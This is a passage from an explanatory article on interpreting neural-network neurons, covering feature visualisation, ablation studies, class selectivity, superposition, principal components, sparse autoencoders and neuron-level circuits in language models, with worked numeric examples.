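Here s_opt is the correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its class, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.24, 0.6 and 0.2 in some layer, the score would be 0.1. For an optimised image of a cat, a score of 1 would mean that it resembled cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 that it resembled them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

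The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and textures. But the low scores extended into layers whose neurons supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to resemble real cats. They concluded that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

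The low scores are good evidence that optimised images put most of the network into an unusual state. They are weaker evidence about the neurons that make the network output "cat", because the correlation counts every neuron in a layer, including those with little effect on that output. The test covered only one network and one way of visualising its last-layer neurons, so the result may not hold for neurons in the middle of the network.

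Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone able to modify a network can make its optimised images uninformative while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

### Several images and other evidence

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as a building block to combine with other tools. Erhan and colleagues had already suggested displaying all the different peaks that a search found, rather than a single image. Later methods deliberately produce varied images, for example by optimising a set of images both to excite the neuron and to differ from one another.

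If a neuron's response has two peaks, a varied set of optimised inputs can reveal the one that a single search would miss. Borowski and colleagues found that nine reference images tended to help more than one did, and that adding weakly activating images also helped. But knowing more peaks still doesn't show how the neuron responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that two functions can share five or ten peaks and behave very differently even close to them, and that the same argument applies to lists of top-activating photographs.

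The defenders' case is stronger when the other evidence comes from controlled changes to the input. For the curve neurons in InceptionV1, drawn curves roughly confirmed the peaks that optimised images had suggested. They also showed how quickly the response fell on either side of each peak, which the optimised images could not show. Adding photographs may help less, since participants in the covering task did no better with five photographs and four optimised images than with nine of either kind.

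Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend combining optimised images with other methods, and using them to explore what a neuron might respond to rather than to confirm it. An image full of wheels, for example, is a good reason to test a neuron on wheels with and without the rest of the car. It can also be informative to search for the image that makes the neuron's total before the ReLU most negative. *Learned Features* does this for a neuron in InceptionV1 whose optimised image shows wheels, and finds an image with what look like eyes. A researcher who saw only the wheels would have had no reason to test the neuron on eyes.

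## Whether a neuron's response reveals its role

A plot can accurately show what excites a neuron without showing what the network uses it for. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski gave an early demonstration in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988). They trained a network to estimate a surface's curvature from a shaded image, without information about where the light came from. The network had 122 input, 27 hidden and 24 output neurons, and each output neuron stood for a range of curvatures and orientations.

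Lehky and Sejnowski then tested the hidden neurons as a physiologist would test cells in the visual cortex, by showing them bars of light. Many responded best to bars at a particular angle, so under the standard interpretation they would be bar or edge detectors. But the network had learned only from smoothly curved surfaces, and it used these neurons to estimate curvature.

The bar test correctly described the neurons' responses, but it would have been a mistake to infer their purpose from the word "detector". Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a neuron's function depends on its projective field as well as its receptive field. The projective field is the neurons it sends its activation to and the weights on those connections. In their network, the outgoing weights showed that some hidden neurons helped determine the orientation of the curvature, while others helped tell bumps from hollows.

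### Reading the outgoing weights

Neuron B in the bicycle network is a simple example of a neuron whose response plot doesn't reveal its role. B becomes active above 25 °C, and its activation rises with the temperature. Its only outgoing connection is to neuron C, with a weight of −4, so its role is to switch C off in hot weather. If the weight were 4 instead, B's plot would be exactly the same, but C's activation would rise steeply in the heat.

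Outgoing weights are harder to interpret when many layers separate a neuron from the output. In language models, one shortcut is to skip those layers. *NEAT* (2025) starts from a list of words that represent a concept, such as hate. It sets one neuron at a time to zero and passes the layer's output, with and without that neuron, directly to the part of the model that scores possible next words. It labels the neurons that most change the likelihood of the listed words "concept neurons".

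This shortcut links a neuron to words the model might produce, which a list of inputs that excite the neuron cannot do. However, it misses any effect the neuron has through the skipped layers. If neuron B were in a language model, it could have no direct effect on the output and still control a later neuron that has a large effect.

### Removing a neuron

Ablation measures a neuron's effect through all the later layers. The experimenter removes the neuron or fixes its activation, runs the rest of the network as usual and records the change in the output. The simplest choice is to set the activation to zero. Another is to set it to the neuron's average over a dataset, which removes the variation but keeps the neuron's typical contribution.

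The table shows both choices for neuron B, with rain and wind held at their earlier values. B's average over the seven temperatures is about 0.43.

| Temperature | C with B intact | C with B set to 0 | C with B set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 °C | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 30 °C | 1 | 3 | 1.29 |
| 35 °C | 0 | 4 | 2.29 |
| 40 °C | 0 | 5 | 3.29 |

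Setting B to zero changes C only above 25 °C, where B is normally active. Setting B to its mean also lowers C at 20 and 25 °C, where B is normally inactive. It barely changes C at 30 °C because B's activation there is already close to its mean.

Ablation holds one neuron at a fixed value while the others vary, so, as with fixed inputs, the result depends on the value chosen. It can also produce combinations of activations that no input would produce. For example, setting B to zero at 40 °C leaves A at 5, but at this rainfall and wind speed, any weather that raises A to 5 also activates B. The later layers may respond to such a combination in ways that reveal little about how they normally work.

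For larger groups of neurons, the choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared them in language models on groups of neurons selected for their importance to a task. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 for one selection method and 0.80 for the other. Exceptions included two models in which one method's groups seemed less necessary under mean ablation.

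Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input can lead to a very different conclusion about its role than setting it to zero. Suppose a language model's neuron has an activation of 5 on every question. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's answers if later layers depend on that constant, but copying its activation from another question would change nothing.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin of the model's answer by 27%, and that the group passed the usual comparison with randomly chosen neurons. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other questions had almost no effect. Setting them to zero showed that the model depended on these neurons, but not that they carried information about the particular question.

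### The 2018 deletion study

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0.

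The researchers tested three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each neuron to zero and measured the effect on the network's performance. (In the convolutional networks they removed a whole channel at a time.)

Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that selective neurons, such as "cat neurons", are no more important than neurons with confusing responses. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship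 came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign in the ImageNet network that selective neurons mattered more.

Morcos and colleagues also found that removing neurons did more damage to networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than to networks that had learned from correct labels. How much a neuron matters therefore depends partly on how its network solves the task.

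The study gives good evidence against using class selectivity to measure a neuron's overall importance. It is weaker evidence against interpreting single neurons in general, because a neuron can have a clear response without favouring a class. A curve detector that responds equally to the curves in cups, wheels and faces could have a class selectivity near zero. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features like these. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions a study by Ukita that measured selectivity for orientation and found that removing highly orientation-selective neurons reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

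The choice of zero also affects the comparison. An always-active neuron, such as the one with a constant activation of 5, may have no selectivity, yet setting it to zero disturbs the network on every input. Now suppose that a dataset has ten equally common classes, and that a neuron has an activation of 10 on cats and 0 on everything else. Setting it to zero can change the network's answer on at most a tenth of the images, however important it is for recognising cats. Setting it to its mean of 1 would change its activation on every image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting neurons to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, and the study used zero for its main results.

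### Small averages and large effects

Averaging over classes can hide a neuron's effect on a single class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the deletion experiment and looked at each class separately. In one of their networks, which sorted photographs into 365 types of place, one neuron responded most strongly to beds.

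Removing the bed neuron lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, even a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points.

Removing a neuron reduced the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the neurons in the same layer as the bed neuron. This figure alone would be weak evidence of specialised roles, because the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often look impressive partly by chance. The match between the damaged classes and the images that excited the neurons is stronger evidence, because random damage would be no more likely to affect bedrooms when the removed neuron responds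 to beds.

Zhou and colleagues agreed that class selectivity poorly predicted a neuron's overall importance, but found that it predicted the largest drop in accuracy on a single class fairly well. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the affected class was not always the one the neuron preferred. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of VGG-19, another image classifier, improved accuracy on some classes.

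*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) removed small groups of neurons from a 512-neuron layer in a scene classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%, and at choosing among all 365 classes.

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
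| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |

The network relied on about 20 neurons for almost all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, yet those neurons hardly mattered for the average scene. The experimenters chose them by how much damage removing them caused, so another 20 neurons with snowy top images might not have the same effect.

### When other neurons compensate

A neuron can also seem unimportant because another neuron does the same job. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on cats and 0 on other images, and the network classifies an image as a cat whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing just one of them doesn't change any classifications, which would suggest that neither helps to recognise cats, but removing both makes the network miss every cat.

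Removing neurons in groups can reveal such duplicates. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the 2018 result for single neurons, but their results favoured selective neurons when they removed several at once. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

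The effects of removing single neurons do not always add up, even approximately, to the effect of removing them together. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The separate effects summed to a negative number for every group, but removing the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases. The group's effect was typically only about a tenth the size of the sum. When the study scored single neurons on two halves of the same data, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.059 in one setting and −0.366 in another, so a list of the most important neurons would have changed with the choice of texts.

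A model can compensate more fully if it is trained further after neurons are removed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons that seemed to represent parts of an event, such as who acted or when, removed them and then trained the model to label those parts. Removing the "time" neurons made every model worse at labelling times, by 2.4% to 4.9%. Removing the "agent" neurons harmed two smaller models but improved two larger ones, by 14.4% in one case. Removing the "location" and "manner" neurons had little or no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Because of the extra training, the test measures whether the model can do the task without the neurons, not whether it was using them.

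### Training networks without selective neurons

Ablation can show what happens when a trained network loses a neuron, but not whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training with a negative α discourages selectivity, while a positive α encourages it. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, an 18-layer network trained in the ordinary way had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity dropped to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network.

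A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and about 95% with accuracy falling by roughly two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity harmed accuracy more than reducing it did. In the Tiny ImageNet network, accuracy fell significantly at the smallest positive α tested and was about 25% at α = 5.

Training might have shifted selectivity from single neurons into weighted combinations of neurons, where the training penalty would not have measured it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, which suggests that training had reduced selectivity instead of just shifting it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so some selectivity may have shifted into combinations of neurons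 in those layers.

These experiments show that an image classifier can work well without many class-selective neurons. An ordinary network may still use the ones it develops, and the losses for bedrooms and waterfalls show that one such network did.

### Claims that could turn out false

Later in 2020, the same two researchers argued more broadly in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) that a striking picture of a neuron can create a strong feeling of understanding even when the picture is inaccurate. They say such a picture encourages people to assume that it represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is typical of the network.

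Their remedy is to state in advance what result would count against a claim. They begin with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that selective neurons exist is better, but finding them would not show that the network uses them. The prediction that removing these neurons will reduce accuracy can be tested by ablation.

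The strongest version of a hypothesis about a neuron's role predicts which inputs the network will handle worse without that neuron, and how much worse. If a network needs its curve-selective neurons, removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective neuron should reduce it more. Leavitt and Morcos compare this with a rival prediction, that removing a curve-selective combination of many neurons will do more damage than removing any single one, so that the result would help decide between the two explanations.

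The proposal would make claims about neurons much clearer, but a failed prediction would still need careful interpretation. If two curve neurons compensated for each other, removing either one might not reduce accuracy, even though the network used both. The prediction that damage is proportional to selectivity is also stricter than most claims about neurons require. A neuron's effect depends on its outgoing weights as well as its response, so a less selective neuron with larger weights could matter more.

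Leavitt and Morcos give a good example of a causal test from research on image generators. Bau and colleagues (2019) found groups of neurons that controlled whether features such as windows or people appeared in the pictures. Changing the neurons and seeing the windows change is better evidence of the neurons' role than finding that they are active whenever a picture contains windows.

### Testing responses against effects in language models

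*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared ways of finding neurons for English and Chinese in 17 language models. Ranking neurons by activity gave different results from ranking them by an estimate of how much changing them would affect the loss. A neuron could be highly active for a language without being important for predicting text in it.

Choosing neurons by their estimated effect can identify groups with specific roles. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) chose neurons this way for 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. When neurons chosen for physical reasoning were removed, the models instead wrote well-formed sentences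 with wrong conclusions. This is evidence that roles can be separated, but it doesn't show that response plots would have found these neurons.

A fairer test of response plots would choose neurons by their responses and then measure their effects. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) did this with words that have two meanings, such as "match" and "light". It selected neurons that responded more to one sense of a word than the other and removed them by setting them to their mean activations. It then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Across 53 words in GPT-2, removing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either kind of sentence.

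Here the response did predict the role, at least for groups of neurons. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as removing comparable neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. The absolute changes were also very small.

Tests of written descriptions often check only how the neuron responds, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does with its generated images. A description can pass such a test even if it leaves out how the neuron affects the network's output.

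*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* goes further by intervening on one neuron in layer 23 of a language model. The neuron's description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The prompts required the model to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, it had to work out Texas and then answer Austin. The researchers varied the neuron's strength from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city.

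Steering this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. The description is about the neuron's input, but it also fits this effect on the output well. The neuron seems to help the model go from a state to its capital, since without that step "Texas" is the natural answer.

The result is stronger evidence of the neuron's role than a high score for predicting activations, because a neuron that was merely active near state capitals would not have changed the answer. But the researchers had picked the neuron with the largest estimated contribution among those that promote capitals, so the result is little evidence of how often descriptions match effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had earlier found little or no causal support for descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers also tested the capital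 neuron only on prompts about capitals, and its effect on other text that contains "is" could be quite different.

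## Single neurons compared with directions and learned features

A plot of a polysemantic neuron mixes its responses to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for other quantities to plot. The usual alternative is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations of the neurons in a layer. For neurons with activations n₁, n₂ and n₃, one example is 0.5n₁ + 0.5n₂ − n₃. A direction has a single value for each input, so researchers can plot it like a neuron's activation.

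### Three features in two neurons

Researchers found polysemantic neurons in image networks early on. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The article also reports that the neurons Geva and colleagues examined in a small language model in 2020 responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

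One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: whether a photograph contains a cat, a car or a tree. A cat at full strength adds (1, 0) to the activations of the two neurons, a car adds (0, 1) and a tree adds (0.7, 0.7). Three neurons in the next layer can recover the features.

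| Photograph | n₁ | n₂ | Cat: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Car: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Tree: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tree at half strength | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and tree | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both cats and trees. No neuron in this layer responds to trees alone, but the next layer can still distinguish the three features when one of them is present at full strength. It fails to detect a faint tree, and it classifies a cat and a car together as a tree.

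These mistakes matter more when the features occur together more often. If cats and cars each appear independently in 1% of photographs, they appear together in one photograph in 10,000, and the cat detector misses 1% of cats. If each appears in half of the photographs, the detector misses half of the cats. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

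A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If we remove the car from the example, neuron 1 still responds to cats and trees, but the two neurons now represent only two features. The cat's strength is exactly n₁ − n₂ and the tree's is n₂/0.7, even when both are present.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks adopt such an arrangement during training. They gave small networks a list of features, x, to squeeze into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then reconstruct:

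h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When a network had five features to store in two numbers and the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning often absent, it stored extra features in overlapping directions. In networks with 20 features and five numbers, the overlapping features first appeared as pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had numbers, however sparse the features were.

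Two features stored in opposite directions show why the ReLU matters. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the results are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. Without the ReLU, the second result would be −0.8. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so even with the ReLU the results are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

Elhage and colleagues measured the overlap by scaling a feature's direction to length 1, taking its dot product with every other feature's direction, and adding up the squares. In the photograph example, the result is 0.49 for the cat and 1 for the tree. When the result is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself does, as the cat and the car together do for the tree.

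These experiments show that superposition can arise through ordinary training. They used synthetic data suited to superposition, and the researchers wrote that it was very unclear which findings would generalise to real networks.

Elhage and colleagues also explained when it makes sense to interpret single neurons. If a layer's numbers pass straight into another weighted sum, we could rotate them and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing the network's outputs, so no individual number in that layer is special. An activation function applied to each number separately breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to line up with neurons. In their terminology, the neurons then form a privileged basis, but features often still fail to line up with them.

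### Principal components

One way to choose directions is to find those along which the activations vary most. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance over a dataset, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the first component weights them equally and accounts for 95% of the total variance, while either neuron alone accounts for 50%.

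*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations based on such components are more complete and more interpretable than those based on neurons. A complete explanation accurately reflects what the network does, and an interpretable one makes sense to people. A layer's equation, for example, would be complete but hardly interpretable.

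Dey and colleagues measured completeness in two ways in AlexNet, an image classifier. In the layer fc1, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in activation, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share. They then removed components or neurons in order of variance. In most layers, removing the top components lowered the classifier's accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

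The first comparison favours principal components by construction, since no other set of 42 directions at right angles can account for more variance. The size of the gap is still informative about AlexNet, because it would be small if the neurons varied independently. The second comparison shows that the network uses much of this variance. But removing the top components also removes more variance than removing the same number of neurons, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

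In the interpretability test, 22 people saw two rows of pictures for each component or neuron. One row ran from the low end of the direction to the high end, and the other was a shuffled copy. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

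This test is closer to a response plot than a test that shows only the strongest examples would be, because its pictures cover the whole range of the direction. However, people may recognise a smooth transition without being able to say what changes, and the study was small, with 22 participants judging one network.

Principal components also cannot undo superposition. Two neurons have only two components, so three features cannot each have their own. If every photograph contains exactly one of the three features and each is equally common, the first component is (0.7, −0.7), with cats at one end, cars at the other and trees in the middle. The second is (0.7, 0.7), on which trees score slightly higher than cats and cars.

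The directions found also depend on the method used. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a set of stripe-detecting filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which does not require the directions to be at right angles to each other, recovered all three. Two other methods recovered none.

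### A larger test on people

Dictionary learning doesn't require the directions to be at right angles to each other, and it removes the limit on their number. It looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that adding up a few of them roughly reproduces any of the layer's activation patterns.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with dictionary directions in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. The task followed Borowski and colleagues' two-choice design, with nine strongly activating photographs and nine contrasting ones as references.

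For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on them into ten directions with no negative weights. They then tested whichever direction was the strongest on the largest number of those images.

In their first experiment, as in earlier studies, people could answer without noticing what the neuron responds to. For example, if the contrasting photographs show monkeys and the strongly activating ones do not, people can just rule out the monkey. The second and third experiments therefore drew the contrasting photographs from similar categories.

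| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Accuracy rose with layer depth for dictionary directions but showed no clear trend for neurons. The directions affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the directions' greater clarity did not come from choosing unimportant ones.

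Whether ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret than VGG16 also depended on the unit of analysis. It scored higher on dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference on neurons. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each direction's weights were, from 0 for equal weights on every neuron to 1 for a single neuron. The averages were 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. They took the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50, which would make its neurons a poor guide to how interpretable the network is.

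The results are good evidence that many neurons mix patterns that people can recognise separately. They do not show how well a dictionary for a whole layer would work, because each dictionary came only from images that excited one particular neuron. People still chose correctly more than three times out of four with single neurons, so directions have a real but moderate advantage.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

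In language models, researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of z). The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a learned feature, and its column in W_dec gives its direction. The three detectors in the photograph example could serve as the first half of a small SAE. A tree activates the third detector at 0.4, so its column would be (1.75, 1.75), which gives back 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 for each neuron. Real SAEs are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with 73,728 features for one layer of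 Gemma-2-2B, 32 times as many as the layer has numbers.

One fault of SAEs is that different training runs can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported this for SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the amount of data also matters. They compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already near the level of the full run.

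Ghosh and colleagues also cite a more reassuring result, that the unstable features carried little information and fell within groups of directions that did recur. Several dictionaries may then divide up the same activity equally well. Still, a learned feature might not reappear if the dictionary were trained again, whereas a neuron is part of the network itself.

A second fault is that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, where each direction stood for one feature. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the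 recovered features were among the most common.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed part of the SAE at random values or kept it close to them. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for picking out concepts with a few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests therefore cannot establish that an SAE has found the network's own features. The results do not show that the features of trained SAEs are meaningless, because the partly random SAEs still learned their remaining weights.

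Learned features can also be incomplete or polysemantic. In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because other features cover them. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because a snake feature already covers that word. A plot of the general feature would then have unexplained gaps.

### The case for neurons in language models

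If learned features have such faults, the extra network must be useful enough to justify adding it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the belief that it is. The study compared neurons with SAE features as parts of a circuit, a small portion of the language model that accounts for a particular behaviour. A circuit with fewer parts is easier to study.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and published SAEs with eight times as many features as the layers they rewrite. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". There were four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun in between, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, 300 pairs of sentences served to select a circuit and 40 further pairs to test it. The researchers measured the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one,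 which we can call m, and used it to define two quantities:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the value with everything ablated, and ablation sets a part to its average activation. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Dey and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, and in their case more is better.)

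Two changes from earlier work removed most of the advantage of SAEs. The first was to measure the activations of a language model's neurons instead of the outputs of the blocks that contain them. Each block passes its neurons' activations through a further set of weights to produce its outputs, which are not a privileged basis. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second change was a better way of estimating which neurons matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of m over several steps between two inputs. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The alternative, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that match the network on the given input, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of m. It needs one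 backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each word position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

The researchers then traced the circuits behind the state-capital questions in a version of Llama tuned for conversation. They found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups an earlier study had found by using a learned dictionary on a different model. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

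This is strong evidence that researchers can localise some behaviours in language models without training a dictionary. Working with neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of an SAE, because the model computes the neuron activations itself. But neurons in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning each. In the photograph example, two neurons are enough to distinguish cats from cars, but a test without trees would not show that neuron 1 also responds to trees. A verb-agreement neuron could likewise respond to many other things in other text.

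Choosing 23 of 257 neurons leaves most of the Dallas circuit without a clear description. According to the study, a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and better descriptions and ways of grouping neurons are needed. The study used simple sentence patterns, and its comparison depends on the SAEs available. The result also applies only where there are neurons. The residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a language model's layers, has no activation function for each number, so directions remain the natural choice there.

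### Training networks to have readable neurons

Researchers can change how they train a network to make its units easier to read, instead of searching for readable units after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

Zero weights make a neuron's responses easier to plot. The more weights are zero, the more often every path from an input to the neuron is blocked, which leaves fewer inputs to vary or hold fixed.

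A neuron with only two incoming connections can still respond to unrelated things if each connection carries one of them. Constraints on training can also reduce performance. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded image classifiers for class selectivity, accuracy fell. The method also does not help explain a network that already exists.

Some common model designs may already make individual neurons easier to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that gated neurons let a model hold more features without losing sparsity, and notes that mixture-of-experts models send each input through only some of their neurons. Gated neurons could explain the small circuits in Llama, but the study did not test this by comparing designs.

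### Held-fixed values for directions

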